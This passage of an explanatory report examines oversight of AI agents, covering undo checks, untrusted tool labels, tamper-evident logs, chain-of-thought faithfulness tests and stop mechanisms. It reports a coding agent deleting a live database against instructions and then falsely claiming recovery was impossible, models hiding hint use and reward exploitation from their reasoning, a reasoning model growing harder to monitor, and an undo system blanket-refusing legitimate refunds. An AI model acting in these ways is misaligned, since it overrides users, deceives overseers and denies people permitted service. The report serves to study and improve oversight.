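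The airline gains may have come just from refusing changes. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, but the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same test. The test therefore gives no evidence that searching for an undo works better than a blanket refusal. The task score also measures whether the agent did its job, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

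In the retail results, POLAR with GPT-OSS-120B blocked 150 attempts to process returns of delivered items because it treated them as external effects. Many customers have good reason to return something, and if a shop blocked every action it could not undo, its refund agent would pay no refunds. Besides looking for a way to undo an action, the shop therefore needs limits and approval for actions that can't be undone.

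### Why tool labels need a trusted source

A program that treats actions differently according to their class needs information about what each tool does. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's supplier give it labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi report that, under the standard, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust the source.

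The same supplier provides both the tool and its label, and the label does not restrict what the tool can do. A malicious supplier could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an agent program that asks for approval only before changes would run it without asking. A careless supplier could cause the same result by adding a delete option and forgetting to update the label.

Labels can also mislead when developers write them honestly. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools with their own draft ratings and found differences for 118. If an agent program asked for approval before using tools in class R2 or above and relied on the labels, it would skip approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the ratings, and ask unnecessarily for 41 others. Ten tools that they rated irreversible were labelled read-only. Some of the differences arise because MCP has no label for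 compensable actions.

Their ratings are not a reliable reference standard either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and gave 67 tools a higher class. In one case, the AI suggested that a browser search tool had no effect, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. A tool's class can therefore depend on the options the agent chooses each time.

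The shop has only four tools to classify, so it can label them itself. It should treat any new tool as irreversible until someone has checked what the tool does and tried the undo on a test order.

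## Records and explanations of an agent's actions

The shop needs a reliable record of the wrong refunds so that it can reverse them. It also needs to know what caused them so that it can prevent more. Part of the cause may lie inside a model, and the model's explanation of why it acted can be inaccurate.

### What a trace contains

A useful trace records messages, tool calls and their results, any approval and who gave it, and the versions of the model, the agent program and the instructions in use at the time. Companies can easily forget to record the versions. If the shop's log refers only to "the returns policy" and somebody has since corrected it, staff will read the corrected text and find nothing wrong.

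To connect these records, the agent program gives each refund request an identifier. It also numbers the steps and notes which earlier step led to each one. One of the faulty refunds might leave this trace:

| Step | Follows from | Contents of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Request to return a £20 item; versions of the model, the agent program and the returns policy |
| 2 | 1 | Order lookup, which returned two items at £20 and £60 |
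| 3 | 2 | Edit to the order record, "refund £80" |
| 4 | 3 | Payment of £80, with the payment service's reference number |
| 5 | 4 | Email to the customer |

Staff can work backwards from the £80 payment. The lookup returned the right prices, so they can rule out the order database. If the agent hands part of a job to another company's agent, it must pass on the identifier too, or nobody can join the two companies' records.

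### Logs that reveal tampering

An administrator can edit an ordinary log, and a company that has made an expensive mistake may want to. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists the alteration or deletion of logs after an incident among the threats a record should withstand. Tamper-evident logs let other people detect such tampering, but don't prevent it.

They rely on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different code. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, every decision about a tool call adds one row to a table, and each row's hash depends on the row before it:

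hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁, n, contentsₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function and n is the row's number. If someone changes £80 to £20 in row 500, the row no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, row 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the table. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

Someone who controls the whole table can get round this by recalculating every later hash. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to a place where the company cannot change it, such as an outside timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that if the operator controls the log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. The records can stay private because only the hash has to leave the company.

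How often the company sends the hash matters a lot when an agent acts fast. If the shop sent it once an hour, someone could rewrite the record of the entire twenty-minute incident before the next hash went out. Sending it every minute would take almost no resources.

Checking a chain means going through all of it, which would be awkward if one customer wanted proof about one refund. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the shop supplies the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The public logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity work this way. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80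 million events took only 3 kilobytes.

None of this ensures that a record is true or complete when the program writes it. The chain will still verify even if some of the agent's actions never reached the log. The shop would find the gap only by comparing its log with the records of another system, such as its accounts or the payment service.

### Identifying an agent to other companies

Companies can compare their records more easily if both know which agent was involved. When a browser agent visits a website, the site normally sees an internet address and a "user-agent string", a short text that names the visiting software. Anyone can copy the string, so the site also needs to check the visitor's address against a published list of the agent's addresses.

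*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, together with home or local IP addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, using a digital signature that websites could check against a key published by OpenAI.

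A signature gives the website good evidence that a request came from a particular product, which helps it block a faulty agent or complain to the right company. It doesn't necessarily identify the person who instructed the agent or show that they authorised this purchase. To establish these things, the website would need an identifier linked to a trace held by someone else.

Some developers have a reason not to identify their agents, since websites may block them. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant". That may justify allowing the agent on a website, but it is a weak argument for hiding that it is an agent, because the website's operator needs to know whom to contact to correct a mistaken order.

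### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Information was missing most often for agents that businesses build into their own workflows (66% of entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

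Several findings bear directly on traces:

- Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces.
- Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only warned users who had reached a usage limit.
- Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- Twenty documented a way to pause or stop. Four that could run autonomously did not.

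Developers also published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and information about outside testing was missing for 23. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page adds that developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found ample information about capabilities but little about safety.

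The survey used only public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four companies sent substantive comments. A blank entry therefore means the researchers found nothing, and some business customers may receive much more under contract. The disclosure figures also predate the EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which began in August 2026. Even so, a shop choosing an agent from public information often could not have learned whether it could get a usable trace.

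### What records cost

Storage is the smallest problem. If the refund agent ran all day, it would make 172,800 tool calls. At 10 kilobytes per call, the records would take up about 1.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly 310 gigabytes over six months, which fits on an ordinary disk. Saving the full prompt for every model call would take much more space, but most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so the program can store the repeated text once.

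Privacy is more difficult because a complete trace contains customers' addresses, purchases and complaints, and deleting a row would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each row's hash from the decision and a hash of the sensitive contents, and storing the contents in separate encrypted columns. When the retention period ends, the program clears those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain, which can still be verified. For short, predictable contents such as phone numbers, the program should also include a secret random value in the hash and later delete that value. Otherwise, someone could recover the number by hashing every possibility.

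After erasing the contents, the shop could still prove that the agent paid a refund at 10:14, but it could no longer read the customer's message or the prompt. If the customer complained a year later, the shop could confirm the payment but not explain it.

Traces can also reveal trade secrets, including a shop's fraud checks, an agent builder's instructions and the model's full reasoning, which some providers only summarise. An anchored hash lets a company keep a record secret now and show it later to a court or auditor, who can confirm that it has not changed since the hash was anchored. However, a company can disclose only the information it has. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's tool for building business agents, where the platform cannot foresee how each customer will use an agent and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

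### Four kinds of explanation

People use "explanation" for several things that differ in what they can reveal and in how anyone can check them.

| Kind of explanation | What it offers | How to test its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record of events | What information the agent received and what it did | Check the hashes and compare with other companies' records |
| The model's own account | Reasons the model writes before or after acting | Plant an influence and see whether the account mentions it |
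| Attribution to inputs | Which information changes the decision, and how often | Change that information and run the agent again |
| Evidence from inside the model | Concepts active in the model while it works | Alter a concept and see whether the output changes as predicted |

The model's own account is the cheapest of these and the easiest to read, so companies are likely to rely on it. One form is the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through the problem before answering. The other is the reasons the model gives in its final answer or when someone asks later.

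Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it corresponds to the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so most tests look for inconsistent behaviour. Young (see below) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

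### Planting a hint

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models' chains of thought disclosed using them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, so length was not a sign of honesty. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

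Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions in general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. Another AI model then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged the hint.

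The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
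| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Some explanations may have been right to omit the hint. Any extra text can change a model's answer, so a model may occasionally have switched to the hinted answer for another reason. This could matter most for the first hint, which coincided with only 650 changed answers.

The results also depend heavily on who or what judges them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one method and seventh under another. Estimates for DeepSeek-R1 vary even more between studies. It scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and possibly an updated version of the model. Chua and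 Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% for R1 on a related test, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

These figures are useful for comparing conditions within one study, but a claim such as "this model is 75% faithful" means very little on its own. Across the studies, reasoning models often leave out something that probably affected their answer.

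Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the answers rarely mentioned the hint because the prompt only required the model to select one answer. Either way, if the shop keeps only the agent's messages to customers, it discards most of the evidence about the agent's reasons.

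The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions. One warning sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes both to whether order A is older than order B and to whether B is older than A. Models trained to reason did better than others but still sometimes failed.

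### Influences that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from tools, but most earlier tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked the models for help with matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's preferences, such as her political conservatism. This information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

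They then checked how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference.

Some answers will have matched the preference by coincidence, and an accurate explanation of those answers would not mention the preference. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the same model took a firm position without the information. Coincidence may still explain part of the difference, because answers followed the preference somewhat less often when the preference came from a tool. The experiment tested opinions and advice, using a tool call that the researchers had written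 in advance, and did not measure how agents explain payments.

Still, this test is the closest of these to the refund agent's situation. Suppose the order file includes a customer's earlier complaints, and the agent becomes more generous to people who complain a lot. That influence would come from a tool and would have to be inferred, and the models recorded this combination least often.

Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven models, but in four of those, mainly because the models left out more of what came from the user. The gap widened in four other models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

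A second AI model can read the whole transcript and look for signs of tailoring that the chain of thought does not mention. Gema and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6-Luna, which scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, but made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, scored slightly higher with the chain of thought in both cases.

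Sometimes there is no written reasoning to check. *Think Fast* (2026) found that leading models can reliably follow a chain of five or six steps without writing any of them down. The refund agent needs fewer steps to find the returned item, read its price and apply the refund rule. A chain of thought should be more informative about long, difficult tasks, in which the model needs to write out its work, than about these routine decisions.

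### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful if it exposes the behaviour that overseers most want to catch. Researchers call this property monitorability. It differs from faithfulness because an overseer may need only one revealing sentence.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

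OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The finding does not show that Astra usually conceals its reasons, but it makes the chain of thought weaker evidence when a company most needs it. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

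The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

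### Testing which inputs change a decision

To attribute a decision to its inputs, researchers change one piece of information, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. This method does not require the model to explain its decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses this approach to find influences that models do not mention. It covers decisions on job applicants, loans and university admissions, including 2,500 artificial loan applications. The method looks for features that change the decisions, removes those that the chain of thought mentions, and counts the rest as unmentioned biases.

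To separate real effects from chance, it uses McNemar's test, which compares pairs of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's first language. In 920 pairs, the decision stays the same. In 60, the change turns an approval into a refusal, and in 20 it does the opposite. The test ignores the 920 and asks how surprising a split of 60 to 20 would be if language made no difference:

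(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20

A value above about 3.8 would be unusual for a single comparison. A lender that tests many features will find some unusual results by chance, so it must use a higher threshold. *Biases in the Blind Spot* corrects for this.

This evidence is much harder to fake than a written reason, but it would show the lender only that language affects some decisions, not whether it affected a particular woman's. Even if the lender ran her application 50 times with each language, the result would describe how the model tends to treat applications like hers. Agents also complicate the method, because changing one fact may lead the agent to make different tool calls and collect different information. The test finds only influences that someone thought to vary.

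### Looking inside the model

The most ambitious approach examines the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the model's internal state at a given moment into a ranked list of words.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the model's final state, now and later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 samples of text to get a table of effects, J. The lens then calculates

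word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the part of the model that converts its final state into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the current state makes the model more likely to use at some point, even if it never uses them.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence, but the lens detected "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". In another example, the lens showed that the model had internally identified suspicious search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

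Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these concepts affect the model's answers, since a list of plausible words would prove little by itself. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model's answer changed to rugby. They also split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens can see and the rest. Swapping the visible part, which was only about 6 or 7% of the whole, put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

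This partly meets what OpenAI asks for, because it can reveal reasoning that the model has not written down. It also gives better evidence of cause than a chain of thought, since researchers can alter a concept and watch the effect. The lens also picked up words such as "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in how developers scored it. This was a useful check because the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model.

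But information can shape a model's output without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it to predict the next word. The model used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the events took place. Anthropic also reports that when researchers blocked the representations the lens reads, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. A routine refund might therefore depend largely on processing that the lens does not capture.

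The lens also works best for concepts that the model stores as a single word or word fragment, and Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete. They developed it on Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one. A shop that rents a closed model over the internet never receives the model's internal numbers, so it cannot use the lens itself and would have to ask the provider.

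### What the shop can find out

With a full trace, the shop can answer most of its questions about what went wrong that morning without asking the model. It can list the overpaid customers, find the first wrong refund, and see which version of the policy the agent had received. It can also see who approved a change, but not whether they read it properly.

The trace also shows whether the agent received a changed policy or wrong prices. If it did, the model's explanation would add little.

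If the policy and the prices were correct, the trace shows that the model misapplied the rule but not why. Its chain of thought might include the claim that the customer "returned the order". This is worth investigating, but staff should test it before treating it as the cause. They could rerun 100 of the affected requests with payments switched off, once with the full instructions and once with one passage removed. If 95 go wrong with the passage and two without it, they have good evidence of what to fix.

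They still cannot be certain of the reason for any single refund, because the model may respond differently each time. This hardly matters to the shop, which can recover the £60 regardless, but it matters much more to a rejected job applicant who wants to know whether her age counted against her.

### What a duty to explain can demand

EU law requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. Given these experiments, a company should not be able to meet that standard just by forwarding the explanation its model generates. The explanation may be correct, but neither the company nor the applicant can tell from the text alone.

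The duty is easiest to meet if ordinary software makes the decisive calculation. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into computer code and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. The code then shows accurately how the program reached the answer. Similarly, the bank in the earlier loan example could have its model sort the applicant's payments into categories and use a fixed formula to calculate what she could afford. She could spot a payment in the wrong category by reading the sorted list, without knowing anything about the model.

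This does not work for judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as which of two good candidates to interview. A company could reasonably be required to support its stated reasons with tests showing that the outcome changes when the supposed reason changes, but not when the applicant's age or sex changes. It should also have to admit when it cannot establish the reason for an individual decision. Where the law requires a specific reason, as it does for American lenders, a company that cannot establish one should not let the model decide.

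A legal minimum score for faithfulness would be premature, because a model can pass or fail depending on how faithfulness is measured. Lawmakers would do better to require companies to keep the inputs, tool results, instructions and model version. With these records, a court-appointed expert could repeat the decision and test the explanation, provided the model is still available. Providers regularly withdraw old models, and a duty to keep records for six months is much less useful if the model is withdrawn after three.

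## How agents in use are supervised and stopped

Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that people who stop an AI agent are usually correcting it or tired of waiting. The study uses records of the company's own products from late 2025 and early 2026. The records come from its coding agent, Claude Code, including a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made using Anthropic's models.

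### Approving, watching and interrupting

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the program around ten times. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

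In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Most of these users were probably still at their desks, because half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns are harder to supervise, and the shop's faulty refund agent lost £12,000 in only twenty minutes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

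Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. In 11% of these pauses, it asked for approval before acting. Such pauses help when the model treats a case as doubtful, but the refund agent would probably not have asked about a rule it was applying consistently.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Only 0.8% of the tool calls by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

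The low share of irreversible actions is partly due to the work these agents do. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit many files before anything leaves the computer. In contrast, the refund agent sends an email with every fourth tool call, so at least 25% of its actions are irreversible by the same standard. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that made 500 tool calls would take four irreversible actions on average.

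People were also less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. They were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where manual checks found none.

That model was Claude, the same product Anthropic was measuring. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. The company also could not link separate tool calls by customers' agents into sessions, or tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. The 0.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate for one company's customers, and other companies' agents may differ.

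Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. This conclusion suits a company that sells agents, and it conflicts with AESIA's preference for prior approval in high-risk uses. Data on how often people catch bad actions would be more useful here than data on how often they approve actions, which cannot settle the disagreement.

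### What repeated approval requests do to attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An employee with this bias might approve an £80 refund because the agent proposed it, without checking the price of the item. Clicking "approve" can also become a habit when requests are repeated.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to object when asked about the whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether.

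Anthropic also commissioned a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

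| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automatic check would have stopped six more commands. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the check missed (about 5% of 116) than those it blocked (about 15%).

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or tiredness may explain the decline, but most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start. At 30 payments a minute, an employee approving the shop's refunds would reach 50 requests in less than two minutes.

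The testers had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own company's data, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the automatic check blocks harmless ones. Anthropic published the results to support making the automatic check the default for many customers from August 2026. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that a fairer test would probably narrow it but not reverse it.

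A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence because users chose between the two methods, so the groups may have had different tasks. An AI model also graded the harm.

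The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This is a good reason for the shop to ask for approval rarely. If a program checks each refund against the item's price, only the mismatches need to reach an employee. On an ordinary day, she might see five requests instead of thousands, each with a reason to look closely.

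### What stopped AI systems in reported incidents

Usage data mostly cover agents that caused no reported incidents, while Perez's incident study covers reported harms and near harms. He took the AI Incident Database as it stood in May 2026 and excluded 80 records that he had used to develop his method. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole collection.

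He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213, 972 involved no stop. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism built into the system | 32 |

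Built-in mechanisms accounted for only 13% of the stops. Most stops depended on an organisation with the power and willingness to act.

The total depends on what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is recorded as having no stop. However, the rules count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two responses look similar, and treating them alike would change the figures.

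#### Missing powers and missing technology

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. He found none that would have been impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system with the means available but did not. In the other 632, someone would first have had to create the legal power or build the technology to do so.

The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of those 632 cases and technical in 126. Agentic systems showed the reverse pattern:

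| Type of system | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The last row does not apply directly to the refund agent, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another system. A car that cannot detect a hazard in time has a different problem from a payment program that carries on after someone has cancelled it. Khan's tests of agent frameworks are better evidence of technical faults in software agents.

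Agentic systems were also more likely to be stopped, in 32% of the 120 incidents involving them compared with 18% of incidents involving non-agentic systems. Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as involving a system that resisted a stop, and neither is clear evidence of a system acting to avoid shutdown. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

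#### How reliable the classifications are

In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

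Agreement between the two models did not guarantee accuracy either. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five of them. He could not give an agreement figure for the choice between a legal gap and a technical one.

That choice also depends on how Perez treats deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. He counts these cases as legal gaps because he thinks they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Many could reasonably count as technical instead, since platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance. The overall split would be even if 190 of the 506 legal cases moved to the technical column. Perez does not report how many of the 506 involve this kind of content, so readers cannot tell whether reclassifying those cases would be enough.

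The database is biased towards publicly visible harms. People are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than an agent that quietly overpays a shop's customers. The median incident dates from 2024, before companies used software agents on today's scale.

### Three stops compared

Three better-documented cases show how one group may notice a problem, another may be able to stop it and a third may have to repair the damage.

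| | Replit, July 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The user | Amazon researchers | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs |
| Who could stop it | The user or Replit | Anthropic | Hugging Face on its own servers, OpenAI at the source |
| How long it took | The damage was complete before anyone noticed | Under five hours from the written order | Days at Hugging Face; 23 days at OpenAI after an alert in June |
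| What was restored | The database | Access to both models, in stages | Servers and credentials, but not the secrecy of copied data |

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his own account, posted online at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him the data could not be recovered. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data.

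A stop button would not have helped Lemkin, because the agent had finished the deletion before he knew about it. His instruction to change nothing was only text in the prompt, and the agent still had access to the database. Withdrawing that access would have actually restricted the agent. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate development databases from live ones.

The agent's false statement about recovery could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the data by hand. An agent's claim that something is irreversible needs checking as much as a claim of safety does.

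### Withdrawing a model from everyone

The government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also stopped every agent that depended on them, although none had gone out of control.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to Thursday 11 June, when Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the government. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that officials were reportedly also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access.

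Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not do so. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

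The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Stopping everyone was technically easier than a narrower stop, which would have required information that Anthropic had never collected.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but companies would have to collect sensitive information from millions of people for an event that may never happen. Dividing access by customer or type of use would often be less intrusive, though it would not have satisfied this order.

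#### Disputed evidence

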